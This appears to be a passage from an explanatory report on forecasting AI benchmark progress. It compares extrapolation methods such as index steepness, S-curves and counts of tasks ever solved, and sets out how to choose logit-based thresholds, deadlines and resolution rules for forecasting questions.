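Predicting a date from the index also requires the benchmark's steepness, a. Suppose the best system scores 174 on the index and 50% on a new benchmark, and the index record keeps rising by 14 points a year. Reaching 90% then takes another 2.20/a points. If a is 0.2, that is 11 points, or about nine months. If a is 0.08, it is 27 points, or almost two years.

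We can tell which value of a is right from an older system's score, but not from the best system's. A system with an index score of 160 would get 6% on the benchmark if a is 0.2, and 25% if it is 0.08. Running a few older models on a new benchmark is therefore a cheap way to narrow the range of dates. The calculation works less well for tests of a specialised skill, and Ho and colleagues suggest that extrapolating the benchmark's own scores may be better in those cases.

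### Counting the tasks that any model has solved

A record score comes from one system, and usually one run. Counting every task that any model has ever solved shows which tasks are already possible, even if no model can solve them reliably.

In October 2025, Epoch AI did 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3. Epoch also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web.

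| Number of runs | Solved at least once by GPT-5 | Solved at least once by ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | – |

Each doubling of the number of runs added about one point less than the doubling before it. If that pattern continued, GPT-5 would never get beyond 50%. As a check, Epoch AI had GPT-5 try ten of the unsolved problems 100 more times each, and it solved none.

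Across all the runs Epoch AI had collected, models had solved 165 problems, or 57%, at least once. Epoch AI estimated that unlimited further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent would add at most 7 percentage points, and that the other models might add 6 more, though it acknowledged that the second figure was a guess. This gave a cap of 70%.

The cap applies only to the models that existed at the time. Epoch AI uses a simple example to explain why a problem may be out of reach. The problem takes ten steps, and GPT-5 gets each step right half the time. GPT-5 would solve it about once in 1,000 attempts, and would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it once. A successor that gets each step right 90% of the time would solve it on 35% of attempts. A moderate improvement in reliability can therefore bring many more problems within reach at once.

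This happened on Tier 4 within months, when GPT-5.2 Pro's record run passed the earlier count of 13 problems. According to Epoch AI, it solved 15 problems, including four that no model had solved before.

On Tiers 1–3, the count lasted longer as an upper limit, since the record was still only 50% early the next year. Later scores are hard to compare with it because Epoch AI had assumed that at most 10% of the problems were faulty, but the review it announced in May 2026 flagged about a third. If no model could get credit for those, only about 193 of the 290 problems were solvable, and models had solved 165 of them, or 85%, by October 2025. The estimated cap of 70% may therefore have reflected faulty problems more than the limits of the models.

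Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version, or about 248 of 285 private problems. That is 83 more than all earlier models had solved between them in October. But Epoch AI had corrected 123 problems in these tiers, so the corrections could account for the whole increase. If they do, the newer models' main advance was to reliably solve problems that some earlier model had solved at least once. Checking this would require results for each problem.

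Faulty tasks also complicate the count for SWE-bench Verified. At least one model had solved 87% of the tasks, but OpenAI's audit implies a ceiling of about 83.6%, so the count probably includes some remembered solutions. The method fails completely on multiple-choice tests. With four options per question, ten runs of pure guessing would answer 94% of the questions correctly at least once.

### How far ahead each method works

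The table ranks the methods by their error on past records. The last column is a judgment, because nobody has tested these methods systematically over periods of a year or more.

| Method | Typical error on past records | Useful range |
|---|---|---|
| Release date to general ability to score | 8 to 10 points | about a year |
| Training compute to general ability to score | 10.5 points at best | little use for closed models, whose compute is seldom public |
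| S-curve through the benchmark's own records | 12.5 points | six months to a year, once scores are in the steep part |
| Count of tasks ever solved | no systematic test | the next record or two, with no date |

Only the general-ability method works for a new benchmark with scores near zero, and the benchmark's difficulty is still very uncertain. The number of tasks that at least one model has solved is best used as a check. If a fitted curve predicts that the record score will pass that number within a few months, the forecast requires models to solve problems that no model has solved yet, not just become more reliable.

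All four methods assume that progress will continue much as before, so none of them could have predicted the arrival of reasoning models. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to their ability scores in early September 2024 would have been slightly too low over the following year. They chose this starting date because it was the hardest case for the method. Every model that set a record on their scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

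A small error in forecasting ability can produce a large error in forecasting a benchmark score. On a benchmark with a = 0.2, an error of five ECI points, like Cotra's, turns an expected score of 50% into 73%. But the same error shifts the date when models reach 50% by only about four months, so forecasting that date would be more reliable than forecasting the score on a fixed day.

These methods also can't predict changes to the test. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both its original task set and the enlarged one. Each doubling of the time horizon on the original set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the enlarged set, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If a forecaster fits a trend to one version and the question resolves on the other, the forecast will probably have the wrong growth rate as well as the wrong starting point.

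Forecasters can at least notice a change in the pace of progress soon after it begins. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, their method usually detected a doubling within two or three months if all models sped up together. Detection took considerably longer with noisier data. False alarms were also frequent, so a forecaster should look for other evidence before changing a predicted date.

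## How should thresholds and deadlines be set?

A question about a benchmark score is most informative when well-informed people think the record is about as likely as not to reach the threshold by the deadline. A question writer can find such a threshold by checking how far records on other benchmarks rose in a year, measured in logits. Based on the gains of 2025, a record that is now 30% has about an even chance of reaching 64% in a year. The gains of 2026 suggest a threshold closer to 70%. A threshold of 35% would be too low, because models would almost certainly pass it.

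### Why even odds are best

An outcome with probability p conveys −log₂ p bits of information when it happens. If a question has a 99% chance of resolving Yes, a Yes conveys almost no information, while a No would convey a lot but has only a 1% chance of happening. The question's entropy is the average information from the two answers, weighted by their probabilities.

| Chance of Yes | Bits from a Yes | Bits from a No | Average (entropy) |
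|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.51 | 1.74 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

About twelve independent questions with a 99% probability yield as much information as one at 50%. But the writer doesn't need to hit 50% exactly, because any probability between 30% and 70% gives at least 88% of the maximum.

Entropy measures how uncertain an answer is, not how much it matters. A question with a 2% chance of Yes can be worth asking if a Yes would change an important decision. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) includes a "non-extreme base rate" among the main qualities of a good question and treats relevance to decisions as secondary, because its aim was to test forecasters.

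An AI forecaster also estimated each question's probability so that any question below 2% or above 98% could be dropped. So few were that extreme that all were kept. But human forecasters who reviewed 149 of the questions judged 25 trivial or uninteresting, so checking for extreme probabilities isn't enough.

### From the current record to a threshold

The procedure has six steps:

1. Look up the record on the day the question opens.
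2. Estimate the ceiling, and divide the record by it.
3. Convert the result to logits.
4. Add a range of recent one-year gains, also in logits.
5. Convert back to percentages, and multiply by the ceiling.
6. Choose one or more thresholds inside the resulting range.

Logits are needed because percentage points don't transfer between benchmarks. The record on Cybench rose 47 points in 2025, and adding 47 points to a record of 72% would give 119%.

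The results of AI Digest's survey for 2025, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, give four one-year gains. The last column applies each gain to a benchmark with a record score of 30% (−0.85 logits) and a ceiling of 100%.

| Benchmark | Starting record | Record at the end of 2025 | Gain in logits | Same gain from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 80.9% | 0.51 | 42% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40.7% | 0.78 | 48% |
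| OSWorld | 24.5% | 72.6% | 2.10 | 78% |
| Cybench | 35% | 82% | 2.14 | 78% |

The median gain is 1.44 logits, which takes the record from 30% to 64%:

−0.85 + 1.44 = 0.59, and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.59)) ≈ 64%.

Going from 30% to 35% is a gain of only 0.23 logits, less than half the smallest gain in the table. A model would pass 35% in about two months at the median pace and in five months at the slowest.

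If the ceiling is instead 90%, the record is a third of the ceiling, and the same steps give a range of 41% to 73% with a middle value of 61%. A writer with no published audit could check 50 random tasks by hand. If five are faulty, the true share of faulty tasks is probably between 3% and 22%, a wide range but enough to rule out a threshold of 97%.

### Finding a deadline for a fixed threshold

Sometimes the threshold matters for its own sake, perhaps because it matches the score of human experts. The writer can then work out the deadline instead:

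months = 12 × (logit of threshold − logit of record) / yearly gain.

For a benchmark now at 30% with a ceiling of 100%, the results are as follows.

| Threshold | Months at the slowest 2025 pace | Months at the median pace | Months at the fastest pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 7 | 5 |
| 65% | 34 | 12 | 8 |
| 80% | 52 | 19 | 13 |
| 90% | 71 | 25 | 17 |

A deadline taken from the median column gives a question roughly even odds of resolving Yes. The shortest times are the least reliable because records jump when new models come out, so a single release can determine whether a question with a five-month deadline resolves Yes.

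### How far to trust four gains

Four past gains are too few to give a wide safety margin. If next year's gain comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to fall below the smallest of the four, above the largest, or in any of the three gaps between them, so it has only a 60% chance of falling within their range. The smallest gain was 12 points and the largest was 48, so a benchmark at 30% has about an 80% chance of reaching 42% within a year and about a 20% chance of passing 78%.

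Even this assumes the four cases are independent, but they come from the same year and largely the same models. The OSWorld figure is also doubtful because its makers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

The gains depend heavily on the starting date. The starting records for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath already include OpenAI's o3. Starting from the pre-o3 records of 55% and 2% would make their gains 1.24 and 3.52 logits. The median of the four gains would rise from 1.44 to 2.12 logits, and the even-odds threshold would be 78%.

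Faulty tasks also distort the two smallest gains. OpenAI's audit implied a ceiling of about 83.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI's corrections implied one of about 57% on the original FrontierMath. Measured against those ceilings, the gains were 1.60 and 1.22 logits, and the even-odds threshold for a benchmark without faulty tasks and with a record of 30% rises to 73%. But a gain measured close to a ceiling is very sensitive to the estimate of that ceiling. If the true ceiling on SWE-bench Verified was 90%, the gain was only 0.82 logits. Benchmarks whose records stayed well below the ceiling are better sources of reference gains.

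A question writer who knows the benchmark's steepness, a, doesn't need the reference gains. If the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises 14 points in a year, a benchmark at 30% would reach 57% if a is 0.08 and 88% if a is 0.2. Running a few older models on the benchmark to estimate its steepness may therefore improve the threshold more than refining the 2025 figures further.

### Testing the method on 2026

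Five benchmarks have scores from both late 2025 and 2026 that allow a rough test. The starting scores for three of them come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page that compares that model's results with the current best scores. OpenAI reported the latest GPQA score, for GPT-6 Astra. The predictions use the 2025 gains and assume ceilings of 100%.

| Benchmark | Late 2025 | Predicted range | Predicted middle | Best in 2026 | Gain in logits |
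|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 91.9% | 95–99% | 98% | 96.0% | 0.75 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 50.7% | 63–90% | 81% | 74.2% | 1.03 |
| Chess Puzzles | 48% | 61–89% | 80% | 83% | 1.67 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, version 2 | 32% | 44–80% | 66% | 100% | over 4.4 |
| Mystery Game Puzzles | 23% | 33–72% | 56% | 95% | 4.15 |

Three of the five results fell inside the predicted range, which is the expected share, but the other two were far above it. The starting scores are imperfect. The Humanity's Last Exam score dates from July 2025 and covers only text questions. GPT-5.2 ranked second on the ECI at its release, so the true records may have been higher than its scores. On Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro would probably have scored about 52% on version 2, judging by the 15 problems it solved on the old version. Even from that starting score, the top of the predicted range would have been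 90%, below the actual result.

No threshold that the method suggested for Tier 4 would have shown how high models scored. A yes/no question at the predicted middle of 66% would still have been reasonable, because informed people could have doubted in December 2025 that models would reach that score.

Combining the nine gains from both years gives a median of 1.67 logits, which would take a benchmark from 30% to 69%. There is some reason to expect larger gains in 2027, since the ECI record rose about 19 points in the eleven months after GPT-5.2's release, a third to a half faster than the earlier trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on the index has roughly doubled since October 2025. If every benchmark gained twice as many logits as in 2025, a benchmark starting at 30% would reach between 55%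 and 97%, with a middle value of 88%. One company's pace is too little evidence to assume such a large change, but it is a good reason to include a threshold near 90%.

### More than one threshold

A yes/no question can convey at most one bit of information. The table compares other ways to ask about the same benchmark, with a starting score of 30% and a deadline one year away. The probabilities are those implied by the four 2025 gains, plus an assumed 95% chance that a question with a 35% threshold resolves Yes.

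| Question | Information in bits | When it resolves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 35% by the deadline? | 0.3 | probably within a few months | almost no information |
| At least 64% by the deadline? | 1.0 | Yes at any time, No at the deadline | no information about how far past 64% the record went |
| At least 42%, 64% and 78%? | 2.0 | one threshold at a time | three overlapping forecasts to make and score |
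| Score at the deadline, in ten equally likely brackets | 3.3 | at the deadline | forecasters must give a whole distribution |
| Date of reaching 64%, in ten equally likely brackets | 3.3 | when a model reaches it | may stay open for years |

The ladder of three thresholds gives two bits of information instead of three because its answers overlap. A system that has passed 78% has also passed 42% and 64%. If a platform scores the three answers separately, one surprising model can count as three successes or three failures. For this reason, Bosse and colleagues recommend keeping outcomes as independent as possible. A single question asking which of four brackets the record will fall into gives the same information and produces only one score.

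Brackets work well only if the question writer chooses them so that the probability is spread among them. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* has ten brackets, from under three months to over seven. In one set of prices, no bracket had more than an 18% chance, and the answer would convey about 3.0 bits of information. Manifold's first bracket market on FrontierMath had fallen to about 0.6 bits within weeks of o3's announcement.

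For questions that ask for a number, Metaculus advises a range that covers most possible outcomes, not just the most likely ones, with open bounds if there is even a small chance that the result will fall outside it. For a benchmark score, the range can run from the current record to 100%. A range capped at 80% because higher scores looked unlikely would have been too narrow for Tier 4.

Asking when a score will reach a threshold works well if the threshold has a clear meaning, but the distribution of possible dates will be lopsided. A score of 30% would reach 64% in eight months at the fastest 2025 pace and in almost three years at the slowest. It may never get there if the benchmark is retired first. An open upper bound lets forecasters put some probability on "later or never".

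### Shorter deadlines in a series

A platform could also ask a new question every three months and base each threshold on the latest record. A bad threshold would then spoil one quarter instead of a whole year, and forecasters would get feedback sooner.

But dividing the yearly gain by four to set a three-month threshold is misleading. A quarter of the median 2025 gain would raise a record from 30% to 38%, while the actual record may not move at all or may jump to 50%. If new records arrive at random about once every four months, the chance of none in a quarter is e^(−0.75), or 47%. A three-month question may therefore test forecasters' knowledge of release schedules more than their understanding of AI progress. It also can't show whether they can forecast a year ahead, so a series of three-month questions should accompany a one-year question, not replace it.

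Testing delays matter more when the deadline is short. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, and it skips some models. In May 2026 it had no results for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A forecasting question should specify whether the deadline applies to a model's release or to the publication of its score. One workable rule is to count models released by the deadline and allow another 60 days for their results.

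### Checking the score and the rules on opening day

Looking up the record again on opening day takes a few minutes. On Metaculus, moderators typically approve a question within a week or two, and the site strongly discourages changes after it opens. At the rate Tier 4's record rose in early 2026, the starting score has a 29% chance of being out of date after a two-week wait. The question's writer could submit the rule for calculating the threshold and ask a moderator to fill in the number just before the question opens.

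A long-running survey should also show the current record beside the question and keep it up to date until the survey closes. AI Digest updated its reference scores several weeks after its 2025 survey began, and Epoch AI noticed that some of the lower forecasts for SWE-bench Verified seemed to start from the old record of 55%. Adding the median gain to the old record gives 84%, while adding it to the updated record gives 91%. Two people who expected the same gain would therefore have answered seven points apart if they had started from different records.

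The test settings can matter as much as the threshold. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with one version of the software around the model and 62.7% with another, so the choice of software would have decided a question with a threshold of 64%. Question writers should specify the software, the tools allowed and any limit on cost.

According to its question approval checklist, Metaculus assumes a question is about the true answer unless the writer stresses that it is about what a particular source reports. A company's score might therefore count even if it never appears on the official leaderboard. A writer who wants only leaderboard results to count needs to say so explicitly.

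### Naming a successor in advance

*Types of specification problems in forecasting* points out that the longer a question stays open, the more likely the world is to change in a way that makes the criteria unclear. Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%. The rate may well be higher for questions about benchmarks, because developers often correct or replace benchmarks.

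Manifold's question about METR's doubling time will resolve using an updated set of tasks if METR publishes one that is clearly a successor and has comparable difficulty at the same task lengths. METR added longer tasks in November, so this clause turned out to be useful. But someone has to judge what "comparable" means, and forecasters have to guess how that person will decide.

One way to handle such judgments is to appoint experts in advance. Terraform and Goldhaber, in *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, propose a council of researchers with technical knowledge of AI. Their series includes a database of 76 questions. One is whether a neural network will score at least 70% on a school mathematics test. It can also resolve Yes if experts are 95% sure that a competent laboratory could build such a system, or that a result on another benchmark is equally impressive. The question can then still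 be resolved if researchers lose interest in the original test, but its answer may depend on the experts' opinions instead of a published score.

Metaculus would probably find that too laborious, as it normally rejects questions that need more than about 15 minutes of an administrator's time. A numerical rule takes less work. For example, the question could use the corrected version if its makers changed fewer than a tenth of the tasks, and otherwise resolve by the last record on the original. Under this rule, Tier 4 would have resolved at 48%, a poor guide to what models could do by December. If the question writer cares more about models' ability than about a particular test, it is better to use the corrected version and set the thresholds for a sound benchmark from the start.

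### Measures with no maximum

The ECI and METR's time horizon have no maximum score, so questions about them can stay open after individual benchmarks saturate. The ECI record is 174. A rise of 14 to 21 points over the next year would bring it to between 188 and 195, so thresholds in that range would be reasonable.

The main drawback is that the people who run the index can change its scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 when Epoch AI did this. A question with a threshold of 3 would have become meaningless. Question writers can protect against this by stating the scale's two reference scores, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and converting any later scale to match.

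Lewis also argues that equal steps on the index may not be equal steps in ability, because their size depends on the assumed shape of the S-curve, and other shapes can fit the scores just as well. The logit procedure has the same weakness. This matters less for setting a threshold than for measuring progress, since a writer needs only a rough idea of what score is likely, but it is another reason to keep the range wide.

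The same proportional increase in time horizon is harder to achieve from some starting points than from others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The systems found tasks that take people 30 minutes hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. A tenfold increase from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than another tenfold increase to 5 hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose almost steadily with the logarithm of human time. Today's horizons are above that range, so extrapolating by doublings is more reasonable now, as long as the pattern holds for the longest tasks.

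Measurement error is a bigger problem for questions about whether the horizon will pass a particular number of hours. According to Understanding AI, David Rein of METR stressed how noisy its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts at the tasks would raise the horizons by 28–47%. A model measured at 30 hours would then be at 38 to 44, so whether it passed a 40-hour threshold could depend on whether those attempts were counted. METR also fixed a mistake that had affected its measurements on 3 March, less than two weeks after it first published a result for Opus 4.6. A question should therefore specify whether it uses the first published estimate or the one in force at the deadline.

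Asking for the doubling time avoids much of this trouble, because it changed by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's checks. But 10% of 3.6 months is about a third of a month, and Manifold's brackets are half a month wide. An answer of 3.6 months would fall just inside the 3.5-to-4 bracket, so a small change in method could move it into the bracket below. A doubling time also doesn't show how capable the best model is.

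Models can overtake forecasts early even when the scale has no upper limit, as one did with the Forecasting Research Institute's question about the 80% time horizon.

Question writers could also ask about work that has no automatic scoring. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. A question about when the staff will first find one useful could stay open for some time. The logit procedure can't help set its deadline, because a success rate of zero has no finite logit. The answer would also depend on the opinion of a few judges, so the question writer could ask them to grade designs by people and by models without knowing which are which, and to publish both sets of grades.
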